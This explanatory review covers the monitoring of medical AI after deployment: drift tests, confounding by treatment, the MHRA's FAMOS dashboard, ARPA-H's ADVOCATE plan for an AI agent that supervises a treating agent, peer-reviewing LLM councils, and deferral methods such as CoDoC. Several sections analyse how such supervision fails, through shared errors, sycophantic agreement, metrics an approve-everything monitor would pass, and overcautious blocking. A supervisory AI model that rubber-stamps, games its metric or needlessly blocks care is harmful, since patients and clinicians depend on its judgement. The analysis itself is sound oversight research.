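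In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should test separately for a change in the data and a loss of performance, with a stated error rate for each test. This position paper proposes a framework but does not test it in a hospital. The paper cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

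In their scheme, a hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than an acceptable amount:

H₀: M_before − M_after ≤ τ

H₁: M_before − M_after > τ

The hospital tests whether a performance measure, such as sensitivity, has fallen by more than the largest acceptable amount. If the test indicates that it has, the hospital looks for the patients most affected, then collects more diagnoses for them and recalibrates the model.

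Dolin and colleagues also describe a simpler test of whether current performance is below a fixed minimum. The 69-case example uses this test, because it treats the earlier sensitivity of 90% as known. If the hospital had to estimate that sensitivity from a sample, it would need about 157 positive cases from each period to detect the same fall with the same error rates.

Testing the data and the model's performance separately makes sense, since a new scanner can change every image without making the model less accurate. Running the tests in sequence is riskier, because the hospital may never test performance if the data test misses the change. No test of inputs alone can detect a change in how they relate to the disease. Dolin and colleagues include a test for such changes, but it needs confirmed diagnoses, and a hospital with enough of those could test performance directly. Data tests therefore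 seem most useful for giving early warning and helping to find the cause, while the performance test runs regardless of their results.

Overall accuracy can also stay the same while a model gets worse for one group, for example if it improves for men and declines for women. To catch this, Dolin and colleagues propose recording whether each prediction was correct and testing whether the joint distribution of correctness and patient characteristics has changed. This test also needs confirmed diagnoses, and it needs more cases as more characteristics are included. They describe gradual declines within small groups as an open problem. Their framework doesn't cover language models, and it assumes that cases within each period are independent.

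### When treatment prevents the predicted event

Confirmed diagnoses are a fair test of a bleed detector because an alert can't change whether the scan showed a bleed. A model that predicts a future event is harder to check. If an alert leads to prompt treatment that keeps a patient from deteriorating, the record shows an alert with no deterioration after it, just like a false alarm.

This can make a good model look bad, and can also hide a real decline. Suppose that 50 patients a month would deteriorate without extra treatment. At first, staff respond to every alert and prevent half of the events the model predicts. A year later, the model has become less accurate and staff have stopped responding to it:

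| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would deteriorate if untreated | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 40 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who do deteriorate | 20 | 35 |
| Missed patients who deteriorate | 10 | 15 |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 70% |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 67% | 70% |

The model seems to have improved, although it has become worse.

The most reliable correction is to withhold a random share of alerts and measure the model's performance on the patients concerned. This assumes that staff treat those patients as they would if the model didn't exist, which may not be true if nurses have learned to spot the same warning signs from other patients' alerts. This method is also slow. If the hospital in the 69-case example withheld 5% of alerts and used only those patients, collecting 69 positive cases would take almost two years instead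 of five weeks. Withholding alerts is easiest to justify when a model is new and nobody knows whether it helps. Running the model in shadow mode before launch gives similar information, but only about its performance at that time.

Another option is to use untreated patients to estimate how many would deteriorate without treatment, giving more weight to those whom doctors would usually treat. Suppose that 100 flagged patients have similar records and doctors treat 80 of them. Each of the 20 untreated patients then counts as five, so if 8 of them deteriorate, an estimated 40 of the 100 would have deteriorated without treatment. This assumes that the records contain everything that affected both the decision to treat and the outcome. If doctors withheld treatment from patients who looked well in ways the records don't show, the estimate will be too low. The method also requires that every type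 of patient had some chance of going untreated, so it fails if hospital policy is to treat everybody above a certain score.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) adapts CUSUM to this problem. The method also monitors untreated patients, but it checks whether the model's predictions are right for patients with given characteristics instead of measuring its average performance. This reduces the distortion that arises because untreated patients mostly have low predicted risk. The method is valid if the records capture the reasons for treatment or if the bias from unrecorded reasons stays constant over time. The second condition is weaker, but it would fail in the example above, where staff gradually lost trust in the model. In simulations, too much trust can also delay detection,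 because fewer high-risk patients then go untreated.

Retraining alone does not solve the problem. If a model's alerts prevent deaths, a version retrained on the resulting records may learn that those patients were at low risk. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions in which researchers introduced and retrained models that predict death or kidney injury. They found that such models may impair their own function and that of other models. A hospital may therefore need to recheck an existing model when it introduces another for the same patients.

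### A monitoring service in the UK's AI Airlock

The AI Airlock is a programme in which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, works with developers to test AI products and find gaps in the rules. Its pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and included the Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS), a dashboard made by the company Newton's Tree.

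In real time, FAMOS groups incoming data to reveal unusual cases, tracks the AI's outputs, and measures how often clinicians agree with the AI. A hospital can examine individual cases, while manufacturers and regulators see only anonymised trends. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, Newton's Tree tested FAMOS on two companies' chest X-ray products at Leeds Teaching Hospitals and at NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde, in a retrospective study planned for about 3,000 patients.

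The report gives only interim findings. Data reached the dashboard with little delay. Most of the unusual X-rays were unusual because of the patient's position, the direction of the view, or jewellery and other artefacts, and Glasgow had twice as many artefacts as Leeds. The Glasgow data formed four clusters, probably because they came from four hospital sites. These results suggest the service can detect differences in inputs, but the report gives no figures on whether the AI was less accurate for any cluster.

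Over time, readers in Glasgow agreed with the AI more often, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly stable. The MHRA suggests this may reflect automation bias. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or in the early morning. Leeds had three radiographers with over ten years' experience and one trainee, who worked normal hours.

With four readers at each site, one person could have produced the trend, as the report acknowledges. Readers' experience and working hours also varied together, so the study can't separate their effects. Rising agreement isn't necessarily a bad sign, since readers may have been learning from an AI that was usually right. Measuring agreement separately on X-rays the AI read correctly and those it read wrongly would be more informative. If readers increasingly accepted the wrong answers too, that would be much better evidence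 of over-reliance.

MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) concludes that the work showed that continuous monitoring is important. The interim results support the narrower claim that a hospital can collect and display these trends promptly. They don't show that FAMOS detected a loss of accuracy or prevented harm.

The pilot also left open how large a change should trigger action. At a workshop in March 2025, participants suggested a low threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention, with each hospital setting its own (MHRA, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, 2025). They gave a 5% deviation from a benchmark as an example of a change that the manufacturer might need to investigate. How quickly a hospital could detect such a change depends on the measure. A shift in the AI's average output might show up within days, but a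 five-point fall in sensitivity would take about 18 weeks to detect at the hospital in the earlier example. Participants also warned that the dashboard might not reveal changes in particular groups, because it doesn't include demographic data, and that it can't show whether an error has occurred.

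## Can one AI agent supervise another that treats patients?

Drift monitors need weeks of data, but an AI agent that adjusts heart drugs could harm a patient within days. Someone has to check each change before it takes effect, and the US government is funding a second AI agent, still in development, to do most of that checking. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which language models reviewed one another's advice on written cases, and from one company's account of its own product.

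### The ADVOCATE programme

*Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) is a January call for proposals to build two AI agents, one that treats patients with heart disease and one that supervises it. It comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research for the US government. Doctors would prescribe the treating agent to patients much as they prescribe a drug. It would talk with patients between visits, read their health records and data from their wearable devices, and change some prescriptions by itself. The supervisory agent would watch the treating agent in real time, and must be general enough to work later with agents for other diseases.

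Apadula reports in *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program* that the original call also covered patients who had had a heart attack, but that an amendment limited the treating agent to heart failure. Atman Health (2026), one of the companies building a treating agent, explains that heart failure patients need four classes of drug, which doctors introduce and increase over months while checking kidney function, blood pressure and other results. A single wrong adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department.

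The supervisory agent would read what the patient tells the treating agent and what the treating agent produces in response, including its reasoning over several turns of conversation. It would then judge risk, acuity (how urgently the patient needs care), accuracy and uncertainty. Suppose a patient reports swollen ankles, and the treating agent proposes doubling her dose of spironolactone, a drug that removes fluid but can raise potassium to dangerous levels:

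| Judgement | What the supervisory agent would have to work out |
|---|---|
| Risk | How much harm the higher dose could do, and how much harm could come from leaving it alone |
| Acuity | Whether she is ill enough to need a person today |
| Accuracy | Whether the proposal fits her record, including her latest potassium result |
| Uncertainty | Whether the treating agent had good grounds for the proposal or was guessing |

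If these judgements are reassuring, the new dose goes ahead; otherwise, the supervisory agent sends the proposal to a clinician. ARPA-H lets developers decide how to combine the four judgements, but participating health systems must require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. If the treating agent's reasoning gets worse overall, the supervisory agent must stop it and, where necessary, switch it to a safe mode.

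Most monitors discussed so far add a check while a clinician still sees every answer. ADVOCATE's stated aim is for clinicians to stop approving each output in advance. An error that the supervisory agent misses would therefore usually reach the patient.

ARPA-H wants the two agents developed and trained separately, partly to limit "AI sycophancy", the tendency of a model to agree with what it is told. The supervisory agent is to learn from general medical knowledge and the health systems' records, and later from clinicians' corrections. The agents still won't be fully independent, because the call rules out building a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt) from scratch. Both will start from existing models, possibly the same one, and both will learn from the same health systems' records. The comparisons of independently built models suggest that the two agents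 could therefore share some errors.

### The awards and Stanford's design

In September 2026 ARPA-H announced the winning teams and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc will each build a treating agent. Stanford University will build the supervisory agent, and Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in health systems. Tempus says its award is worth up to $9.5 million. *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M* (Pennic, 2026) names Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA as UpDoc's partners. If UpDoc's agent runs on an OpenAI model, Stanford could reduce the number of errors its supervisor shares with that agent by starting from another company's model.

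Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, considers the supervisory agent more difficult than the treating agents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. It is therefore odd that only one team, at Stanford, is building it, because the programme has no competing design to fall back on if Stanford misses its targets. However, Stanford will be able to try its system on three quite different treating agents, which is a reasonable test of whether it depends on the particular features of one.

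Two of those treating agents already have their own safeguards. Atman Health uses a language model to read records and talk with patients, but a rules engine with more than 9,000 clinical criteria makes the clinical decisions. UpDoc's agent checks every proposed action against clinician-written rules. These rules should stop many plainly forbidden actions before the supervisory agent judges them, but the errors that get through may be subtler. For example, the language model might miss that a patient has stopped taking certain tablets, and the rules would then allow a dose that would be correct if the patient were still taking them.

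Stanford's system will have three stages that use progressively more computing power. An outlier filter flags unusual cases, a set of rules screens for known problems, and a "deep-research" auditing agent examines the advice and writes a reason for its verdict on each claim. ARPA-H has published few other details. In the spironolactone example, the filter might flag the dose as unusual for a patient of her age, a rule might flag her last potassium test as too old, and the auditing agent might compare the proposal with her notes and the treatment guidelines.

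This arrangement saves money if the cheap stages can settle most cases, but it limits what the auditing agent can catch. Suppose the agent sees only the cases that the filter and the rules pick out. If those cases include 90% of serious errors and the agent recognises 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Outlier filters are a doubtful way to choose cases, because many errors occur in cases that look ordinary. It would be safer to send the auditing agent every action that could cause serious harm, whether or not it looks unusual.

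The supervisory agent must also respond in under a second by the end of its second year, which seems very little time for an agent that looks things up. Some actions may therefore have to wait for the audit to finish. A delay of a few minutes is usually acceptable for a change of dose, but not for a reply to a patient who reports chest pain.

The teams have only just started. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE*, the programme's web page, gives no results.

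### What the targets would mean in practice

The programme lasts 39 months. An outside evaluator will test the agents with simulated patients from month 9 and with human users from month 21, and agents that fall short may be dropped. The survivors go into studies that randomly assign patients to the treating agent or to usual care. Stanford's system has to exceed these scores:

| What the supervisory agent must do | After 12 months | After 24 months |
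|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the treating agent is accurate | 85% | 95% |
| Recognise high-quality treatment recommendations | 85% | 95% |
| Measure how often the treating agent invents facts | 85% | 95% |
| Judge how uncertain an inference is | 85% | 95% |
| Judge acuity and risk | 90% | 97% |
| Judge whether a task went to the right member of staff | 90% | 97% |

The call doesn't specify what these are percentages of. They may mean that the supervisory agent should have 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity for serious errors. The treating agent's target is a serious error rate below 3% after 24 months. If it barely meets that target, it would make about 300 serious errors in 10,000 actions. The supervisory agent would catch 285 of them and miss 15. It would also flag 5% of the 9,700 other actions, adding 485 false alarms, so 37% of its 770 warnings would be correct.

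The same calculation for the 12-month targets, and for a much better treating agent, gives:

| Out of 10,000 actions | 12-month targets | 24-month targets | 24-month supervisor, better treating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 500 | 300 | 40 |
| Caught | 425 | 285 | 38 |
| Missed | 75 | 15 | 2 |
| False alarms | 1,425 | 485 | 498 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 23% | 37% | 7% |

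A clinician who checks warnings about the best treating agent would therefore find nothing wrong 13 times out of 14. For half of its warnings to be correct, the supervisory agent would need a specificity of about 97% if the treating agent made 300 errors, and 99.6% if it made 40.

Even so, the 24-month figures look quite good compared with having clinicians review every action. Suppose clinicians correct 80% of the serious errors they review. If they review all 10,000 actions, 60 errors get through. If they review only the 770 flagged actions, 72 get through: 57 of the 285 flagged errors, plus the 15 that the supervisory agent missed. That is slightly worse, but the clinicians review a thirteenth as many actions. They may also be more alert when a third of what they read is wrong than when 3% is. If the tedium of reviewing everything reduced their success rate to 70%, 90 errors would get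 through, and using the supervisory agent would be safer.

The result depends heavily on how the supervisory agent combines its judgements. If a poor score on any one of accuracy, uncertainty, or acuity and risk sends an action to a clinician, false alarms accumulate. With specificities of 95%, 95% and 97% and unrelated mistakes, the agent would flag about 12.5% of the acceptable actions, or roughly 1,200 in a set of 10,000 actions that includes 300 serious errors. Even if it caught all 300 errors, only one warning in five would be right.

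If the 95% target means overall accuracy, a supervisory agent that approved everything would meet it with a score of 97%, because 97% of actions contain no serious error. The evaluators can avoid this by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, or by testing on a set in which half the actions are wrong. The errors in that set would need to resemble those the treating agent makes, because planted errors, such as a tenfold overdose, may be much easier to spot.

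### Language models that review each other's advice

No published experiment has tested a finished supervisory agent of this kind on patients, but several have tested whether a second model improves the first one's advice. One used NOHARM, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. Its 100 base cases come from requests that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists in ten fields. The researchers disguised the details and produced ten variants of each case, with changes that shouldn't affect the advice.

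For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a good plan should include the action, and 3 or less means it shouldn't. A plan counts as potentially causing severe harm if it leaves out an action that all three rated 9 or recommends one that all three rated 1. An AI judge compared each model's plan with the ratings. It agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another.

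The benchmark includes a control that does nothing. It had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst model. This comparison is useful because when a supervisory agent blocks an action, the result is inaction, at least until a clinician responds.

Wu and colleagues tried three ways of combining models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In self-review, a model revised its own answer. In a serial chain, another model revised it. In a parallel ensemble, several models answered separately and a final model merged their answers. The researchers scored the results with a severity-weighted F1:

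F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of recommended actions that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the plan included. Severe items count 24 times as much as mild ones, and moderate items 8 times as much.

Combining models didn't always help. Having a strong model in the final position mattered most. With the same final model and team size, reviewing other models' answers beat self-review by 2.6 percentage points. If precision is 90%, that is like raising recall from 60% to about 64%. This small but real benefit supports ARPA-H's preference for a separately developed supervisor more than it supports any particular target.

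NOHARM also shows that a 95% score will be hard to measure. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the raters' scores fell within a three-point span 95.5% of the time. Even by this generous definition of agreement, experts disagreed on about one action in 22. When a supervisory agent disagrees with the reference answer, the reference may be wrong.

The gains were larger in Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*. They gave 100 invented but realistic eye cases to 12 models, arranged in three councils of four. Each model first gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan independently. The four models then ranked all the answers without knowing who had written them, and one model, acting as chair, used the answers and reviews to write a final version. Claude Opus 4.6, which sat on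 none of the councils, graded the results against answers from experts:

| Council | Correct diagnosis, members' average | Correct diagnosis, council | Potential harm, members' average | Potential harm, council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' leading models | 90.8% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Companies' faster, cheaper models | 86.5% | 96.0% | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Open-source models | 83.2% | 91.0% | 38.5% | 22.0% |

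The harm figures include mild harm and count a wrong diagnosis as harmful, so they aren't comparable with NOHARM's rates of severe harm. The grading of harm is also less certain than the grading of diagnoses. A second AI judge agreed only moderately with the first about which answers were harmful. Under the second judge's grading, the benefit for the open-source council was 9 points instead of 16.5, but the benefit was still significant for all three councils.

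Comparing councils with their members' average overstates the councils' benefit, since a hospital that can afford four models could use the best one alone. GPT-5.2 alone produced harmful answers in 9% of cases, while the council it belonged to did so in 16%. It was also more likely than its council to give a complete treatment plan. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that weaker members diluted GPT-5.2's answers.

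They also report that omissions made up 60% of the councils' harmful answers, compared with 45% of the individual models'. They suspect that deliberation discards useful points on which the models disagree. But the councils gave far fewer harmful answers overall, so harmful omissions still fell, from about 14% of the individual models' answers to 10% of the councils'. Answers that contained harmful advice, with or without an omission, fell from 17% to 6%. The councils were therefore much better at removing bad advice than at noticing what was missing. That is a concern for ADVOCATE, because most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions.

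Neither experiment tested the decision that Stanford's system has to make. ADVOCATE's supervisory agent must decide whether another agent's action can proceed, whereas the last model in both experiments wrote a new answer and could repair an omission by adding the missing test. A model might be good at improving a plan but bad at deciding which plans are safe enough to leave unchanged. The experiments also report no sensitivity or false alarm rate for such a decision, so they can't show whether 95% is achievable.

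### A deployed example

Hippocratic AI, an American company, already uses models to check other models during phone calls with patients. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, Polaris, in which more than thirty supervisor models assist the one that talks to the patient. Different supervisors deal with overdoses, laboratory results, the patient's identity, and whether to transfer the call to a person. Some guide the conversation as it happens, while others make the system pause and verify something before a sensitive step. The software also checks the results of its actions. After booking an appointment, for instance, it can check the scheduling system to confirm that the booking exists.

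The company reports these error rates:

| Task | Main model alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results and vital signs | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Medications | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Escalation to a person | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Booking appointments | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Recognising medical speech | 7.3% | 7.3% |

If the two columns describe comparable calls, the additional models removed 99.7% of the medication errors. That is far better than ADVOCATE's target or any result in the published experiments. The difference may arise partly because a supervisor that checks only for overdoses has a narrower job than one that judges any treatment for any disease. But the company reported these figures about its own product, and the results table gives no false alarm rate for the supervisors. An error rate of 0.01% is also difficult to establish, since auditors would expect to find only one error in every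 10,000 relevant exchanges.

The company also rates the system's overall clinical safety at 99.9% and says the system has handled more than 10 million real patient calls. Without independent figures, these claims are better evidence that layered checking is practical at scale than that the system is 99.9% safe.

The last row of the table shows that supervisor models did not improve speech recognition. If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the transcript given to the supervisor will contain a clear "fifty". Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that many apparent reasoning errors start as input errors. They have the system ask the patient to clarify, and the full system handled clarification better than the main model alone, with an error rate of 2.0% instead of 7.8%. ADVOCATE's treating agents will also talk with patients, so its supervisory agent would need the recording, or a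 second transcription, to catch such mistakes.

### Objections to supervisory agents

A supervisory agent may agree too readily with the treating agent, because it reads that agent's reasoning and a fluent explanation can make a wrong dose look right. Training the two agents separately should help somewhat, as the advantage of having another model review an answer in NOHARM suggests. ADVOCATE could also copy a precaution from the eye councils, where each model committed to an answer before seeing the others'. Stanford's system could decide what to do about the swollen ankles before it reads the treating agent's proposal. This would take longer, and it wouldn't help when both agents hold the same mistaken belief.

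Learning from clinicians' feedback could make the supervisory agent more likely to approve actions over time. In the 10,000-action example, clinicians see the 770 flagged actions and dismiss 485 of them, but they never see the 15 errors among the 9,230 actions that went ahead. If developers train the agent on this feedback alone, it will learn to flag fewer actions, because the feedback includes dismissed warnings but no missed errors. Clinicians could also review a random sample of the approved actions, but they would have to read about 615 to find one missed error. Inserting known errors into test cases takes less work, provided they are realistic. Kaiser Permanente plans to run the agents in shadow mode, which would also be a chance to check approved actions before any of them affects a patient.

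Reviewers can also overrule good advice, as GPT-5.2's council apparently did. ADVOCATE's design limits the harm because the supervisory agent refers a disputed action to a clinician instead of substituting its own treatment. A mistaken objection then delays the action, and whether the delay is harmless depends on how quickly someone responds. The 37% figure for doing nothing describes patients who never get the recommended care, so it greatly overstates the harm of a few hours' delay. But if warnings go unread for weeks, a cautious supervisor could do more harm than the errors it prevents. ARPA-H seems to have anticipated this, since it asks the supervisory agent to assess the risk of inaction as well as of action.

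Another objection is that the supervisory agent may not know enough about the patient. NOHARM avoids much of this problem because its specialists could add missing details to the cases before any model saw them. In a clinic, however, the fact that makes a prescription dangerous may be in an old letter. ADVOCATE gives the supervisory agent's developers access to the health systems' records, which answers the objection well if the agent searches the records itself, but poorly if it relies on the treating agent's summary. The 24-month targets require such a summary to retain just over 85% of the original facts, so a summary could meet the target but omit a kidney result, and the supervisor could then approve a dose without seeing that result.

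More information isn't always better, however. Every model Wu and colleagues tested did worse when the cases were changed in ways that were irrelevant to the advice. A full health record contains far more irrelevant detail than a short referral, so developers should test the supervisory agent on whole records. Even these will lack some information, such as a drug prescribed elsewhere.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety", Fierce Healthcare reports. Supporters of the programme reply that many patients don't have that oversight now. According to an analysis that Atman Health cites, 1,454 of the 3,143 counties in the United States have no cardiologist. Without an agent, even an imperfect one, patients in those counties may go months before anyone adjusts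 their treatment.

That is a fair argument for trying the treating agent, but the supervisory agent can only refer a case if someone is available to receive it. The places with the fewest cardiologists have the most to gain from an agent that acts alone, but they are also the least able to answer 770 warnings for every 10,000 actions.

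## Which cases should be deferred to a clinician?

A clinic that can't answer every warning has to decide which cases most need a clinician. Decision theory offers a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the AI is right about a case, and e the probability that the clinician would get it wrong. If a wrong decision costs C and a review costs r, the monitor should defer when:

(1 − p) × C > r + e × C

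The left side is the expected cost of acting on the AI's answer. The right side is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the clinician's own errors. Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 2, and clinicians are wrong 5% of the time. The right side is then 7, so the AI should act alone only when it is more than 93% likely to be right. At 90%, acting on the AI's answer has an expected cost of 10, so deferring saves 3. At 95%, the expected cost is 5, so deferring would add 2.

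The threshold is 1 − e − r/C, so it changes with each of the three quantities:

| Cost of an error | Cost of a review | Clinician's error rate | AI acts alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 5% | 93% |
| 10 | 2 | 5% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 5% | 95% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% | 85% |
| 100 | 2 | 30% | 68% |

If clinicians are wrong 5% of the time, the confidence threshold for deferring to them shouldn't be above 95%, however serious an error would be. Deferring a case that the AI is more than 95% likely to get right makes an error more likely. An agent that both books appointments and changes doses needs a separate threshold for each kind of action, because the consequences of a mistake are so different.

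Many decisions involve two kinds of error that differ in severity. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to missing a cancer, 5 to recalling a healthy woman for more tests, and 2 to a clinician's review. Suppose also that clinicians misjudge 5% of women with cancer and 5% of women without it. The policy with the lowest expected loss is to clear women whose probability of cancer is below about 2.4%, recall those above about 28%, and defer the rest. A woman with a 50% probability is recalled without a review, even though her case is the most uncertain, because the loss from an unnecessary recall is so much smaller than the loss from a missed cancer.

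Estimating p is the hard part. When all five of the Stanford monitor's sub-models agreed, the bleed detector was right on only 91.5% of scans, which is too low to let it act alone given the costs in the first example. Nobody has measured p for patients outside the validated domain, so a monitor should first check that a patient is within the domain and apply the cost rule only to those who are.

### Modelling the clinician as well as the AI

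In selective prediction, a model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. The idea comes from Chow's work in 1957 and 1970. If abstaining has a fixed penalty c, measured as a fraction of the penalty for an error, the model should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. In the first example, c is 0.07, so the threshold is again 93%.

A fixed cost implies that the clinician is equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped this assumption and called the result learning to defer. The two approaches differ in one term of the quantity that training minimises:

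Selective prediction: Σ [(1 − s) × AI's loss + s × γ]

Learning to defer: Σ [(1 − s) × AI's loss + s × clinician's loss]

Here s is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 otherwise, a loss is a penalty for a poor prediction, and γ is the fixed penalty for abstaining. Madras and colleagues proved that the approaches are equivalent if the clinician's loss is the same for every case.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on tumours without pigment. Selective prediction would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the model is right about 70% of them and the doctor about only 60%, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The model should also hand over cases it finds fairly easy if the doctor is better still. Madras and colleagues tested their method on partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers, so the results show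 how it behaves under known conditions, not how it would perform in a clinic.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) gave the method a firmer mathematical basis in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If all errors count equally and there is no penalty for deferring, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right about the case as the model's preferred answer. They treat "defer" as one more answer the model can give, alongside the diagnoses, and train the model on past cases that include the expert's decision. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the best rule.

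They also explain why it can be a mistake to train the diagnostic model first and add deferral later. A simple model might be able to learn to diagnose only one of two groups of patients well, while the expert is always right about the larger group. If the model is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it learns to diagnose the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the expert. This makes better use of the model and the expert, but the model would be dangerous if the expert were unavailable. Joint training is also not an option for a black-box product.

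Clinicians also differ from one another, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how researchers have extended the method to several experts, so that software could choose, for example, between a general radiologist and a brain specialist. To reduce the number of deferrals, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, gave the deferral algorithm an estimate of how uncertain each diagnosis was. When it looked for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on chest X-rays, it deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score of 0.96. Even so, few hospitals would welcome a tool that deferred more than a third of its cases.

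### CoDoC

The best-known attempt to add deferral to a finished product is CoDoC, from Google and DeepMind. The preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) described it, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. CoDoC learns from past cases using only the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis, not the image. It estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right at each score, and defers new cases with scores at which the clinician is more likely to be right.

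The simplest way to find those scores is to try many pairs of cut-offs and keep the best. But few screening patients have the disease, so many pairs perform equally well on past cases and the choice between them is arbitrary. CoDoC instead smooths the scores into continuous curves before comparing the AI with the clinicians. DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* reports that CoDoC typically needs a few hundred examples. For British mammograms, however, the team fitted it on 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers, and used another 48,586 to choose between versions.

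The main test was retrospective and used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. In Britain, two readers normally assess each mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
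| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

In their abstract, Dvijotham and colleagues report 66% less work for clinicians than double reading, with the same detection rate and 25% fewer false positives. The drop in false positives calculated from their table is smaller, about a fifth. The version set for sensitivity would have found about 14 more cancers than double reading, but would also have recalled about 250 more healthy women. They describe its specificity as non-inferior because their test allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points. That margin is generous for screening, since a one-point fall in specificity here means a quarter more false positives.

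The preprint also evaluates deferring to a single reader, who would have read only 15% of the mammograms. With a sensitivity of 64.4%, this approach would have found about 13 fewer cancers than double reading and produced about 100 fewer false positives. The preprint nevertheless calls it more accurate than double reading.

CoDoC also did well on American mammograms, matching radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raising specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers. The team refitted CoDoC on exams from the same source, so this result shows that the method works in more than one place, but not that one hospital could copy another's deferral rule. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial products. No rule based on the confidence scores could have helped much with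 the other two.

DeepMind describes the clinical settings as hypothetical and the data as historical. The clinicians' opinions came from ordinary work, in which they read every case. A radiologist who receives only the cases CoDoC defers would see a different mix, with few easy ones, and might perform better or worse.

### Results since CoDoC

A prospective study of breast screening has since tested a simpler rule: AI excludes low-risk mammograms, and radiologists read the rest. According to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read only about a third of the exams. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, and the recall rate by nearly as much, so about the same share of recalled women had cancer as before. This is much better evidence that such a division of labour can work than a simulation would be. The rule also fits the earlier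 example, where clearing a woman without a review requires a very low probability of cancer. But the higher detection rate doesn't show how many cancers were among the unread exams.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a similar approach to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Dividing the cases between them reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by between 74% and 92%.

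Savings in clinicians' work may be much smaller in a working department. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) used records from a chest X-ray tool already in service to predict when radiologists would disagree with the AI. They disagreed on 6.5% of findings on average, and the expected saving was only 4.8%. False predictions of disagreement were the main obstacle to a better result.

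### Deferral in Thai eye clinics

The burden of a deferral is often much greater than a few minutes of a clinician's time. In Thailand, Google tested software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Specialists could take up to 10 weeks to read a photograph, while the software could in principle give an answer within 10 minutes.

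Google's AI for diabetic retinopathy screening rejected more than a fifth of images as too poor to read, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some spent time retaking or editing it. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports rejection rates of 8% to 39%.

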